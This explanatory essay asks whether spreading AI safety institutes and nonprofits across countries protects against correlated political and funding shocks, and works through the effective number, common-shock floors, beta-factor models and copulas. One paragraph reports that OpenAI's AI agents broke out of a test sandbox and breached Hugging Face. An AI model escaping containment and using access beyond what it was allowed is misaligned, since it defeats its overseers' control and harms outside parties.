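# Tail dependence and the limits of spreading AI safety institutions across countries

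## What does it mean to spread AI safety work across countries as insurance?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain founded the first one in 2023. Other governments followed, and by the end of 2024 the institutes had formed an international network. Nonprofit groups do similar testing and research with private money, most of it from a few philanthropic funders.

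One argument for keeping AI safety institutions in many countries treats the spread as insurance. A government that turns against AI safety can wreck the work at home, but the work continues abroad. This argument is good if institutions fail one at a time, but much weaker if the pressure that brings down one tends to reach the others within the same few years. Finance offers some reason to worry about this, because investments that look unrelated in ordinary times often fall together in a crisis.

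### The institutions at stake

*AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, lists three jobs for an institute: evaluating AI systems, doing basic research on safety, and sharing what it learns with other governments, companies and the public. Evaluation is the distinctive job. Staff get access to a model, sometimes before its release, and test what it can do if misused. The British institute has tested for chemical, biological and cyber risks, for the ability to manipulate people, and for weaknesses in developers' safeguards. Most institutes can only advise. The exception is the European Union's AI Office, which also enforces the EU's AI Act and so can demand information from developers and sanction them.

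The network has ten members: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain's own institute is now called the AI Security Institute. Because names vary, "AI safety institute" here means any body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, whatever its government calls it.

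The network's ten members do not have comparable institutes. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) calls the British institute the only well-resourced one. An earlier comparison, the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, gives 2024 funding figures of more than £100 million for the British institute, 50 million Canadian dollars over five years for the Canadian one, and 10 million US dollars for a single year for the American one. If the British institute failed, the network would lose far more than a tenth of its capacity.

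The nonprofits matter more than their size suggests. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called in two outside nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, and three of their researchers spent six days on its premises. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* traced part of the money behind the investigation to the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which had made the grant to Redwood in November 2025. The closest thing to an independent audit of OpenAI's worst incident therefore depended partly on a private donor.

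Coefficient Giving is by far the largest of these donors. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from summer 2026 whose figures are often best guesses from public information, puts its AI safety grants at about $400 million in 2025. Longview Philanthropy comes next with $60 million, then the Survival and Flourishing Fund with $35 million. On those figures, Coefficient accounts for nearly three-quarters of the 2025 total. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, calls such a dominant funder a single point of failure, and proposes testing for over-concentration by asking whether any other funder could become a grantee's main supporter if the present one withdrew. Lewars thinks the answer is no for many grantees. Lewars advises large donors and declares the conflict of interest, but the bulletin's figures also suggest that funding is highly concentrated.

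### The case for spreading

The case for spreading AI safety work across countries starts with jurisdiction, because each government in the network has legal power over only its own institute. Britain's AI Security Institute is a directorate inside the government's science and technology department. British ministers can reorganise it, cut its funding or close it, but no foreign government has the legal power to do so. If a US president abolished the American institute, the Japanese one would keep its staff, budget and legal footing.

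Differences in how governments fund the work add to the protection. According to the Centre for Future Generations in 2024, the American institute depended on annual funding from Congress, while Canada had budgeted for five years and Britain had promised to maintain its institute's funding level until 2030. The EU's AI Office was backed by a law. Elections also fall on different dates. If a vote goes badly in one country, the institutes elsewhere will therefore be at different points in their budgets, and some may have years of money left.

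Much of an institute's work can also outlive it, because its researchers can take jobs in other countries and its methods can be written down. In July 2026 the network, now called NAAIMES, published its first guidance for outside evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026). According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to define a test's purpose, choose benchmarks, make results comparable, and draw out a model's full abilities, as well as which logs to keep. If one member closed, an evaluator in Singapore or Nairobi could still follow the same procedure.

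However, the most dangerous knowledge is shared least. Canada's institute, part of the same network, has argued for as much openness about evaluations as possible while withholding sensitive material, such as test sets on biological or cyber weapons and details of successful attacks on safeguards. That is sensible, since publishing this material would help attackers and let the test questions leak into training data. But the withheld knowledge survives an institute's closure only if another government already holds a copy or employs someone who remembers it, and the OECD article lists commercial secrecy and national security among the obstacles to that kind of sharing.

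Having an AI safety institute survive in at least one country is most valuable if political interest returns. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, observes that policymakers' interest in AI safety has risen and fallen sharply, and recommends preparing proposals for the next rise, which an AI accident might trigger. An institute abroad that had survived the period of low interest could then supply people and tests. How much this helps depends on how long it takes to rebuild from nothing, and the record is mixed. Britain's institute had recruited prominent researchers within 81 days of its start, while the EU's AI Office still had no head for its safety unit after 104 days.

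Capacity abroad also has to exist before the trouble starts. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the American executive branch could use existing export controls to stop a leading AI company from relocating, and probably would. A nonprofit with thirty staff and no model of its own is presumably easier to move, but it couldn't count on an orderly departure during a dispute with the government.

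### Why people in the field have this worry

The worry is easy to find on forums used by people in AI safety. Benevolent_Rain (2025), in *Have your views on moving abroad changed in the last 12–24 months?*, ran a poll on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and that took up AI safety early. The post observed that much of the movement's funding, talent and organisational infrastructure is in the United States, and suggested that groups in stable democracies might offer visa guides or host legal entities for organisations at risk. Another post from the autumn of 2025, *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US* (2025), gathered forecasts about American democracy, including a 25% chance on the forecasting site Metaculus that the country would no longer be a democracy by 2030. A leading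 trader on Manifold, a rival site that supplied several of the other figures, replied that Manifold's markets were biased and badly worded. These posts are good evidence that some people in the field take the risk seriously, but they don't show how many do or whether they are right.

*There should be more AI safety hubs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, places most AI safety talent in three American cities (San Francisco, Berkeley and Washington) and two English ones (London and Oxford). Even the British institute opened an office in San Francisco to be near the people it wanted to hire.

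The post argues for new hubs, mainly so that mid-career professionals don't have to move and so that the field avoids groupthink. Its candidate cities are Seattle, Los Angeles, Dallas, Austin, Denver, Atlanta and Montreal. A hub in Denver may reduce groupthink as well as one anywhere else, but spreading people out doesn't necessarily spread political risk. Six of the seven cities are under the same federal government as Berkeley, so hubs there would offer no protection if that government became hostile.

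The post also describes the downsides of new hubs, which correspond to the premium on this insurance. New hubs require money and the time of people who could be doing other valuable work. They may also weaken existing hubs, where researchers learn from each other by working in the same building.

### What counts as a failure

An institution's capacity is the staff, money, legal powers, access to models, and independence that let it do safety work. It can lose that capacity in five ways, only one of which involves shutting the institution down.

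Closure means that a government abolishes an institute or a nonprofit winds itself up. Defunding leaves the institution open but with too little money to do its job. A change of mandate can leave the budget and headcount intact while moving staff from safety to other work, such as helping businesses adopt AI. Loss of model access means that developers stop supplying their models for testing, or that a government stops them from doing so. An institute that loses its independence still runs tests, but a minister, a company or a funder decides what it may examine or publish.

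The argument from jurisdiction is strongest against closure and weaker against loss of model access. Many institutes can examine models only because companies volunteer access, and most of the leading companies are American, so a decision in the United States could cut off institutes in several countries. Being in another country also does not help a nonprofit that relies on the same donor as everyone else.

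### Fires and floods

A local shock harms institutions in only one country, as when a new government closes its own institute. A common shock harms institutions in several countries at about the same time, and it can happen without a hostile government. For example, if the largest funder collapsed, its grantees in three countries could run out of money in the same year.

Ordinary insurance shows why the difference matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company insures 1,000 houses in different cities, and that each has a 1 in 200 chance of burning down each year. The company should expect about five fires a year. There might be two in one year and nine in another, but there will be more than 12 in only about one year in 500. If the company keeps enough money to rebuild 12 houses, it can pay all its claims almost every year.

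If all 1,000 houses are instead on one flood plain, where a flood that destroys everything comes on average once in 200 years, each owner faces the same 1 in 200 risk as before, and the average loss is still five houses a year. But most years have no losses, and when the flood comes it destroys all 1,000 houses at once and bankrupts the company, which has money for only a dozen. Adding another thousand houses on the same plain would not help. The company also could not learn much from a long run of years without a ruinous loss, since most years are like that under both arrangements.

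Correlation is the usual measure of where a case lies between these two. It runs from -1 to 1 and describes how closely two quantities move together on average. Two houses on the flood plain have a correlation of 1, because whenever one is lost so is the other. Two houses in distant cities have a correlation of about 0, because a fire in one doesn't change the odds for the other. A negative correlation would mean that one tends to do well when the other does badly. This might happen with AI safety institutes if researchers who lost their jobs in one country strengthened the institute in another.

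AI safety institutions in different countries presumably fall somewhere between the fires and the flood, but nobody knows where. The comparison with finance is an inference from how markets behave. No published study appears to measure tail dependence among these institutions, which is roughly the chance that one suffers an extremely bad outcome given that another has. The closest work is descriptive. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) pointed out that the word "safety" appears nowhere in the 2025 statement on AI from the G7, a group of large democracies, and treated the omission as typical of a wider shift in governments' joint statements about AI. That makes a common shock more plausible, but a government can sign such a statement and still fund its own institute.

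## How much protection is left when failures are partly correlated?

Even without a measured correlation for AI safety institutions, we can calculate how much protection a given correlation would leave. The answer depends on the goal. If the goal is to keep total capacity steady, institutions beyond the first few add little, even when the correlation is modest. Keeping at least one institution open depends on the chance of an event that closes all of them at once, and the correlation can be a poor guide to that chance.

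### Why adding institutions stops helping

Suppose N institutions of equal size each have an uncertain capacity next year. Let the uncertainty in each capacity be measured by its variance s², the average squared distance from its expected value, and let every pair have the same correlation r. Real pairs would differ, but their average correlation can stand in for r. *Isotropic Correlation Models for the Cross-Section of Equity Returns* (Giller, 2024) also assumes equal correlations, for share returns.

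To find the variance of average capacity, start with the total. Each institution contributes its own variance, which makes N·s² altogether. Each one also moves partly in step with the N − 1 others, which adds N(N − 1)·r·s². Dividing the total by N to get the average divides its variance by N², so:

variance of the average = s²/N + (1 − 1/N)·r·s²

The s²/N part reflects local luck and shrinks towards zero as N grows. The part containing r rises towards r·s², so adding institutions cannot remove it. Krause's *Limits to diversification* derives the general version for investments, in which the variance of a large, evenly spread portfolio settles at the average covariance of its holdings (covariance is correlation before rescaling to the range from -1 to 1).

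Markowitz described this limit in *Portfolio Selection* (1952), the paper that founded the modern theory of diversification. He rejected the idea that an investor could remove all risk by holding enough securities, because their returns are "too intercorrelated". In *Markowitz Revisited* (1976), he called the limit the "law of the average covariance".

A more intuitive way to express the same result is the effective number, which is how many fully independent institutions would give the same variance as the correlated ones that exist. Independent institutions numbering n would have an average with variance s²/n. Setting that equal to the formula above and solving for n gives:

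effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)·r)

As N grows, this approaches 1/r.

| Correlation r | 2 institutions | 5 institutions | 10 institutions | 20 institutions | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.3, a network of ten institutes counts as 2.7 independent ones, and recruiting ten more governments would add only 0.3. In the bottom row, where everything fails together, extra institutions add nothing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same point about layering technical safeguards on an AI system: if all the techniques had exactly the same failure modes, the additional layers would provide no protection.

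The table overstates the actual network's protection because it assumes institutions of equal size. Suppose one institution holds 60% of the capacity and four others hold 10% each. Those five would provide only as much protection as 2.5 equally sized, independent institutions even if their failures were uncorrelated, and as much as 1.7 at a correlation of 0.3. Britain's dominance of the network's funding is therefore a problem even without any shared political risk.

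If the correlation were negative, because some institutions gained from the others' losses, five institutions could count as more than five (8.3, at a correlation of -0.1). But because a variance can't be negative, the lowest correlation that all pairs can share is -0.25 for five institutions and about -0.11 for ten, and this limit gets closer to zero as the group grows.

### What measured cases look like

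Researchers also use the effective number outside finance. Clemen and Winkler (1985) applied it to information in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showing that a set of sources with related errors is worth only as much as a smaller set of independent ones. Some of the clearest recent measurements concern panels of AI models that researchers use as judges, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes.

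Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The nine judges were therefore equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above 2.6. The first five judges alone provided 90% of the 2.2.

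Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation, 0.21, among ten judges built from five smaller models, so the ten counted as 3.5 independent ones. They also tested leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges counted as 1.4. In a wider comparison, leading models from different companies shared about as many of their errors as models from the same company. None of these figures carry over to government institutes. But having different owners was weak evidence that the models were independent, and the case for spreading institutes across countries relies heavily on their having different owners.

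The effective number describes variance, and it can be badly wrong about the chance that everything fails, which matters a great deal for insurance. Hossain and colleagues warn that a score of 3.5 doesn't mean that 3.5 independent judges could replace the ten. In Kohli's panel, all nine models were wrong together on 5.1% of the questions, where independence would predict less than 0.1%. But 2.2 independent judges with the same average error rate would all have been wrong on roughly 9%, so the effective number overstated the chance of total failure. For institutions that share one severe threat, it understates that chance.

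### Five institutes and one common shock

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five institutes of equal size each have a 10% chance of closing in any year. If their closures are independent, the chance that all five close in the same year is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose that part of each institute's risk comes from a common shock, which has a 3% chance of happening in any year and closes all five institutes when it does. To keep the comparison fair, we hold each institute's total risk at 10%, so its local risk has to fall. An institute survives the year only if it escapes both the common shock and its own local troubles. Its chance of escaping the common shock is 0.97 and its overall chance of survival is 0.90, so its chance of escaping local trouble is 0.90/0.97, or about 0.928, which makes its local risk about 7.2%.

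Each institute still has a one-in-ten chance of closure. But the probability that all five close together is now 3%, plus a negligible 0.0002% for years in which five separate local shocks coincide. Total closure has become about 3,000 times more likely.

The correlation gives little hint of this. Two particular institutes both close with probability 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.072², or about 0.035, compared with 0.01 if they were independent. To turn this into a correlation, take the difference, 0.025, and divide it by 0.1 × 0.9, the variance of a yes-or-no event with a 10% chance. The result is 0.28, which most people would call a weak or moderate correlation. At 0.28 the five institutes have an effective number of 2.4, and 2.4 independent institutes would all close in about 0.4% of years. The true figure is seven times higher. (Tail dependence is an attempt to measure what the correlation leaves out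 here.)

The chance that at least one of the five institutes closes in a given year is 33% with the common shock, compared with 41% if they are independent, because closures that would have been spread over several years happen together. A government that judged the network by how often it lost a member would therefore prefer the institutes with the common shock, even though that network is far more likely to lose all five at once.

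### The common-shock floor

In this example, a single institute has a 10% chance of closing. The chance that all of them close is 3.5% with two institutes and 3.04% with three. Adding more hardly changes it, and going from five to six lowers it by only about two ten-thousandths of a percentage point. The chance of total failure never falls below 3%, however many equally exposed institutes join. This limit is called the common-shock floor.

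A second institute removes about two-thirds of the risk of total closure, which may be well worth paying for. The third removes much less, and the fourth and fifth add almost no protection, although they may do valuable work in years when nothing goes wrong. If the institutes failed independently, each additional one would cut the chance of total closure by a factor of ten. Cutting the yearly chance of the common shock from 3% to 2% would give far more protection than doubling the number of institutes, and so would finding even one institute that the shock doesn't reach.

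That last possibility depends on the shock closing all five institutes. If it closes only three, and the other two have independent risks of 10% each, the chance that all five close in the same year falls to about 0.03%, a hundredth of what it was. The reach of the common shock therefore matters even more than the number of institutes.

### How engineers met the same problem

Nuclear engineers faced the problem of correlated failures decades ago. Reactors have duplicate safety equipment so that one broken valve or sensor won't cause an accident, but duplicates can share a faulty design, a badly trained maintenance crew or a flooded room. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, university lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, divides the cause of such a failure into a root cause, which is the basic fault, and a coupling factor, which is whatever the components have in common that exposes them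 all to it, such as the same software, staff, procedures or location. For AI safety institutes, the root cause might be a political movement hostile to regulation, and the coupling factor dependence on the same few companies for access to models.

The most widely used model of these failures is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits a component's failure rate into an independent part and a part due to common causes, and beta is the fraction due to common causes.

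Suppose a plant has two identical valves, either of which is enough to keep it safe. Each fails about once in 50 years, but nobody notices until the yearly test. The chance that a valve is broken rises steadily from zero just after a test to about 0.02 just before the next one. If the valves fail independently, the chance that both are broken, averaged over the year, is 0.02²/3, or about one in 7,500. If beta, the share of each valve's failures that come from a common cause, is 10%, the independent part becomes (0.9 × 0.02)²/3, about 0.0001, and the common-cause part is 0.1 × 0.02/2, which is 0.001. The total is about one in 900. Common causes account for nine-tenths of this total, so a third valve would lower it only from 0.0011 to 0.0010.

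Rausand and Lundteigen compare this arrangement with one in which at least two of three components must work. The independent part of the formula changes, but the common-cause part, which corresponds to the common-shock floor, stays the same because the model assumes that a common cause disables every component.

Published figures for beta help show how pessimistic the five-institute example is. The checklist for safety equipment in the standard IEC 61508 gives betas of 0.5% to 5% for the electronics that process signals, and 1% to 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. An older checklist, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, gives 30% to equipment with the worst score on every question. In the five-institute example, the common shock accounts for about 29% of each institute's closure rate, so the example treats the institutes as nearly as badly separated as Humphreys's checklist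 allows. That may be too pessimistic or not pessimistic enough, since nobody designed these institutes to fail separately. Even at a beta of 1%, all five would close together in about 0.1% of years, a hundred times the figure for independent institutes.

These numbers have a weaker basis than they seem to. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the scores in the IEC 61508 checklist look arbitrary and that many of its questions are ambiguous. In a report, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) acknowledges that uncertainties in its own modelling could lead analysts to overestimate common-cause failure in some cases. One step the NRC wants to revise is deciding which components belong in the same group. Analysts usually group components that share features such as mission, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. AI safety institutes share a mission almost by definition, but whether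 that puts them at risk from the same events is a political question that analysts can't answer with a checklist for valves.

### Shocks that reach some institutes and spare others

In 1967, eight years before Fleming's model appeared, the statisticians Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin published a more flexible one in *A Multivariate Exponential Distribution*. It has a separate kind of shock for every possible group of components. Five institutes form 31 such groups, ranging from each institute alone to all five together. Each kind of shock arrives at random at its own constant rate and destroys every member of its group, so an institute lasts until the first shock that includes it. One shock could represent the loss of a donor who supports two institutes, and another could represent a decision in Washington that harms four. The five-institute example is the case in which 25 of the 31 rates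 are zero, leaving only the five local shocks and the one that hits every institute.

Marshall and Olkin's model is widely used because it allows several lifetimes to end at exactly the same moment, which ordinary models of correlated lifetimes rule out. Actuaries use it for families whose members might die in the same car or plane crash. In lending, *Multiple risk factor dependence structures* (2016) cites the joint insolvency of 24 railway firms as a reason to allow for simultaneous default. Kay Giesecke's 2003 work seems to have been the first to apply the model to credit risk, according to *Stopping Times Occurring Simultaneously* (2021).

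Saying that two institutions have a correlation of 0.2 also means very little unless we specify what was correlated. For two components, *Impact of dependence on some multivariate risk indicators* (2015) gives the correlation between their lifetimes as the rate of the common shock divided by the sum of all three shock rates (the common one and the two local ones). For two of the five institutes, this is 0.17, but the correlation between their closures in any one year was 0.28. Both figures are correct and describe the same institutes facing the same risks.

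The model assumes constant rates and independent shocks, and both assumptions fit politics badly. The risk to an institute presumably rises sharply around elections and budget decisions, and independence means that a local closure has no effect on the chance of a general collapse. *A systemic shock model for too big to fail financial institutions* (Mulinacci, 2017) drops the independence assumption. It keeps a single common shock that ends every lifetime, but allows the timing of that shock to depend on the local ones. AI safety institutes could well have a similar dependence. If Britain closed the largest institute in the network, ministers elsewhere might find it easier to close theirs. Engineers would class that as a cascade rather than a common-cause failure. The five-institute example leaves it out, and including it would make total closure more likely.

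### Is losing everything worse than losing the parts?

All of this assumes that it is especially bad for every institute to close at once. Expected loss gives no reason to think so, because correlation doesn't affect it. Each of the five institutes has a 10% chance of closing per year, with or without the common shock, so on average half an institute closes per year, which is 10% of total capacity. Putting all the money into one large institute with the same 10% risk would give the same expected loss.

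Anyone who cares only about expected capacity therefore has no reason to spread it. Markowitz observed in 1952 that an investor who maximises only expected return likewise never has a reason to prefer a diversified portfolio. Since diversification is plainly sensible, he concluded that investors must also care about something else. For AI safety institutions, the reason to diversify would have to be that the last remaining piece of capacity is worth more than the others.

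There are decent reasons to think that it is. One surviving institute could help to rebuild the others, and it would keep alive the relationships with AI companies that testing requires. It could also examine a dangerous model at a time when nobody else in government is able to. If so, what matters is some minimum capacity, and the case for spreading depends on how high that minimum is. This table gives the chance of falling below it in any one year, for the same five invented institutes:

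| Institutes that must stay open | If closures are independent | With the common shock |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.001% | 3.0% |
| At least 2 | 0.05% | 3.0% |
| At least 3 | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| At least 4 | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| All 5 | 41% | 33% |

A single large institute would fall short in 10% of years, whatever the minimum. If one or two surviving institutes are enough, spreading helps a good deal, although the common shock takes away about 30% of the benefit. If four are necessary, spreading barely helps, and the common shock makes a shortfall slightly less likely. If the work requires all five, one large institute would be much safer than five small ones. This last case is plausible because testing the most advanced models takes scarce specialists and a lot of computing power, and a fifth of a good institute might not be able to do it at all.

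The protection also depends on how quickly closed institutes reopen. If every closed institute reopens at the start of the next year, the chance that all five are ever closed at the same time during a decade is 0.01% if they are independent and 26% with the common shock. If closed institutes never reopen, the chance that all five are gone by the end of the decade is 12% if they are independent and 29% with the common shock. The common shock therefore multiplies the risk by more than 2,000 in the first case, but by only about two and a half in the second. Without reopening, five separate local closures can accumulate over ten years instead of having to coincide in one. Most of the advantage of independent institutes therefore comes from replacing the ones that close while others are still open.

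## What is tail dependence, and why can an ordinary correlation miss it?

Tail dependence describes how strongly variables are linked in rare, terrible outcomes. A correlation can be a poor guide to that link because it averages over all possible outcomes, most of them ordinary.

Let X and Y be the capacities of two institutes next year, and suppose that X lands in the worst 10% of its possible outcomes. What is the chance that Y lands in the worst 10% of its own? If the two are independent, it is 10%. If they always rise and fall together, it is 100%. We can ask the same question about the worst 1%, the worst 0.1% and so on. The lower tail dependence coefficient, λ, is the value that the answer approaches as the fraction q shrinks towards zero:

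λ = limit, as q → 0, of P(Y is in its worst fraction q, given that X is in its worst fraction q)

For independent quantities the probability is just q, so λ is 0. If λ is 0.25, then however extreme the disaster at the first institute, there is still about a one in four chance that the second suffers one that is just as rare. The second disaster need not be as large, since the definition compares each institute only with its own possible outcomes. (A matching upper coefficient covers extremely good outcomes.)

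### Separating dependence from individual risk

To see what λ adds to a correlation, we need to change how two institutes' risks depend on each other while keeping each risk the same. Statisticians do this with a copula, the part of a joint probability distribution that describes how the variables depend on each other, separate from how each behaves on its own.

A copula describes how outcomes pair up after each is replaced by its percentile. Suppose a budget of £50 million would be a bad result for one institute, at the 20th percentile of what might happen, and $8 million would be at the 20th percentile for another. Both become 0.2. Every continuous quantity has the same distribution on this scale, with a 10% chance of falling in each tenth of the range, so the copula contains no information about how each quantity behaves on its own.

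By Sklar's theorem (1959), any joint distribution can be separated this way into the individual distributions and a copula, and any copula can be combined with any individual distributions to make a valid joint distribution. If C(u, v) is the chance that X is in its worst fraction u and Y in its worst fraction v, the probability in the definition above is C(q, q)/q. This means λ depends only on the copula, so we couldn't work it out from each institute's chance of losing half its budget, even if we knew those chances exactly.

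### Two copulas with the same correlation

The Gaussian copula is based on the normal distribution, or bell curve. Drawing two normal variables with correlation r and converting them to percentiles gives a pair of outcomes from the copula. The copula's λ is zero for any r below 1. RiskLab, a research group at ETH Zurich, credits this result to the statistician Masaaki Sibuya in its slides and explains that, far enough into the tails, "extreme events occur fairly independently".

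This happens because Y tends to follow X only part of the way. If r is 0.5 and X is 4 standard deviations below its average, we should expect Y to be 2 below its own. For Y to be 4 below as well, it needs separate bad luck worth about 2.3 standard deviations of the variation that X doesn't explain. The further X falls, the more bad luck Y needs to match it. If X is 6 below, Y needs about 3.5 of those standard deviations.

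The Student t copula changes one step. After drawing the two normal variables, we multiply both by the same random number, which is usually close to 1 but occasionally large. *The t Copula and Related Copulas*, by Demarta and McNeil (2005), starts from this construction. When X is extreme, the multiplier was usually large, and Y was multiplied by the same number. Y may have moved far in the good direction instead, which is why λ is less than 1. But the shared multiplier creates tail dependence even when the correlation is zero. In *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk*, Frey and McNeil (2003) interpret such a shared shock in lending as a change in global conditions, such as banks' appetite for risk.

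A parameter ν, the degrees of freedom, controls how often the multiplier is large. Lower values make large multipliers more common, and as ν grows the t copula turns into the Gaussian one. Lecture slides, TU Graz's *Tail dependence (contd.) and rank correlation of elliptical copulas* (2020), give the formula, which is the same for both tails:

λ = 2 × P(T > √((ν + 1)(1 − r)/(1 + r)))

Here T follows a t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With ν = 4 and r = 0, the threshold is √5, or about 2.24. T exceeds it 3.8% of the time, so λ is about 0.08. With r = 0.5, the threshold falls to 1.29, T exceeds it 12.7% of the time, and λ is about 0.25. With ν = 10, λ is only about 0.01 for r = 0 and 0.08 for r = 0.5.

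The next table shows how the two copulas approach their limits when both have a correlation of 0.5. Each entry is the chance that Y's outcome is as rare as X's.

| X is in its worst | Independent | Gaussian copula | t copula, 4 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 32% | 38% |
| 1% | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| Limit (λ) | 0 | 0 | 25% |

In the worst tenth of outcomes, the copulas are so similar that a researcher with a few dozen observations probably couldn't tell them apart, but in the worst thousandth they differ by a factor of about five. Researchers have enough data on share prices to study outcomes that rare, but not enough on AI safety institutes.

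The Gaussian column also shows that a λ of zero doesn't guarantee safety. At the 0.1% level, the Gaussian copula still makes a joint disaster about 54 times as likely as independence would. λ describes only the limit as that level approaches zero, and people plan for disasters at levels above zero.

### Five institutes with a shared level of risk

Closure is a yes-or-no event, so percentiles are of little use, but the same problem arises. Each of the five invented institutes again has a 10% chance of closing in a year, with a correlation of 0.28 between any two closures. With the common shock, all five closed together in 3% of years. Now suppose instead that each year has a shared risk level Q, which varies smoothly and might reflect how hostile governments in general are to regulating AI. Once Q is set, each institute closes independently with probability Q.

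Frey and McNeil show that in models of this kind, the chance that k particular institutes all close is the average of Q^k over all the years that might happen. The 10% risk therefore fixes the average of Q, and the correlation, which concerns pairs, then fixes the average of Q². The chance of losing all five is the average of Q⁵, which the risk and the correlation don't determine. That average depends almost entirely on the worst years, because Q⁵ is only 0.03% in a year when Q is 20% but 59% in a year when Q is 90%.

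A common choice for Q is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. (With a fixed number of institutes, the result is the beta-binomial model.) The average of Q, a/(a + b), must be 0.1, and the correlation, 1/(a + b + 1), must be 0.278, the unrounded figure from the common-shock example. These conditions give a = 0.26 and b = 2.33. Under this distribution, the shared risk is below 1% in about 40% of years and above 50% in about 4%.

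We can now build up the chance of total closure one institute at a time. If k institutes have already closed this year, the chance that the next one closes too is (a + k)/(a + b + k). The first closes with probability 0.26/2.59, or 10%. Its closure is evidence that this is a dangerous year, so the chance for the second rises to 1.26/3.59, or 35%. Each further closure is more evidence of the same kind:

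| Chance that | Shared risk level (beta) | Common shock |
|---|---|---|
| the first institute closes | 10% | 10% |
| the second closes, given that the first has | 35% | 35% |
| the third closes, given that two have | 49% | 87% |
| the fourth closes, given that three have | 58% | 99% |
| the fifth closes, given that four have | 65% | 99.9% |
| all five close (the product) | 0.65% | 3.0% |

The first two rows are identical because each institute's risk and the correlation between pairs determine them. The columns differ from the third institute onward. By that point, the shock has almost certainly struck in the common-shock version, while in the beta version it may just be a fairly bad year. This matters for policy because going from five institutes to ten would cut the chance that all of them close from 0.65% to 0.15% in the beta version, but leave it at 3% in the common-shock version.

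### How much the correlation leaves open

*Model Risk in Credit Risk* (Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro, 2019) works out every possible joint model for a group of interchangeable borrowers with a given default risk and correlation. Applying its formulas to the five institutes gives a chance of total closure anywhere from 0 to 3.5%, so neither column is the extreme case.

At the upper end, no institute closes in 64% of years, exactly one closes in 32%, and all five close in 3.5%. At the lower end, no institute closes in 78% of years, two close in 15%, three close in 7%, and more than three never close. In both patterns, each institute has a 10% risk of closing in a given year, and every pair has a correlation of 0.28. The second pattern would need something to protect the remaining institutes once a few have closed, such as donors rushing to support them.

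The range is also wide in Fontana and colleagues' examples. They consider 100 borrowers who each have a 1.7% chance of default, with a correlation of one-sixth between any two. They measure a very bad year by the 99th percentile, the number of defaults exceeded in at most one year in 100. That number could be as low as 2 or as high as 55, and it is 29 under the beta model.

A good reply is that many of those models are mathematical curiosities. Frey and McNeil compared four smooth distributions for the shared risk, all common in lending or closely related to common models. Once they had fixed the default risk and the correlation, the distributions diverged only beyond about the 99th percentile, and they concluded that the exact choice mattered little in practice. (*VaR and Expected Shortfall in Portfolios of Dependent Credit Risks*, an earlier paper (Frey and McNeil, 2002), found that the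 choice had some effect on extreme risk for weaker borrowers, and a borrower with a 10% yearly risk of closure would be a weak one.) The choice also makes little difference for the five institutes. If we replace the beta model with a Gaussian copula matched to the same risk and correlation, the chance of losing all five rises from 0.65% to 0.76%.

So the choice of smooth curve matters fairly little here, and much less than whether some event would make closure almost certain everywhere. The common-shock example is also a model with a shared risk level, but its Q takes only two values, 7.2% in 97% of years and 100% in the other 3%. Whether anything in politics resembles that second value depends on governments and donors, and we can't learn it from a correlation estimated from ordinary years.

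### The formula blamed for the 2008 crisis

Statisticians gave such warnings well before the financial crisis. In *Pitfalls and alternatives*, an article for risk managers, Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann called correlation "a misleadingly simple linear measure". In a longer paper, *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2010), which had circulated as a preprint since 1999, they accept correlation as a natural measure for risks that follow a normal distribution or one of a wider family of similar distributions. But they argue that risk managers need to understand dependence beyond correlation, and recommend copulas for this. Embrechts presented related work at Columbia University in March 1999 and, according to the RiskLab slides, talked over coffee there with David Li, who later proposed the version of the Gaussian copula that became notorious.

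Banks used models of this family to value collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO pools many loans or bonds and sells claims on them in layers. The bottom layer takes the first losses, and the top layer loses money only if a large part of the pool defaults. The safety of the top layer therefore depends almost entirely on the chance of many defaults at once, and the choice of copula matters most in estimating that chance.

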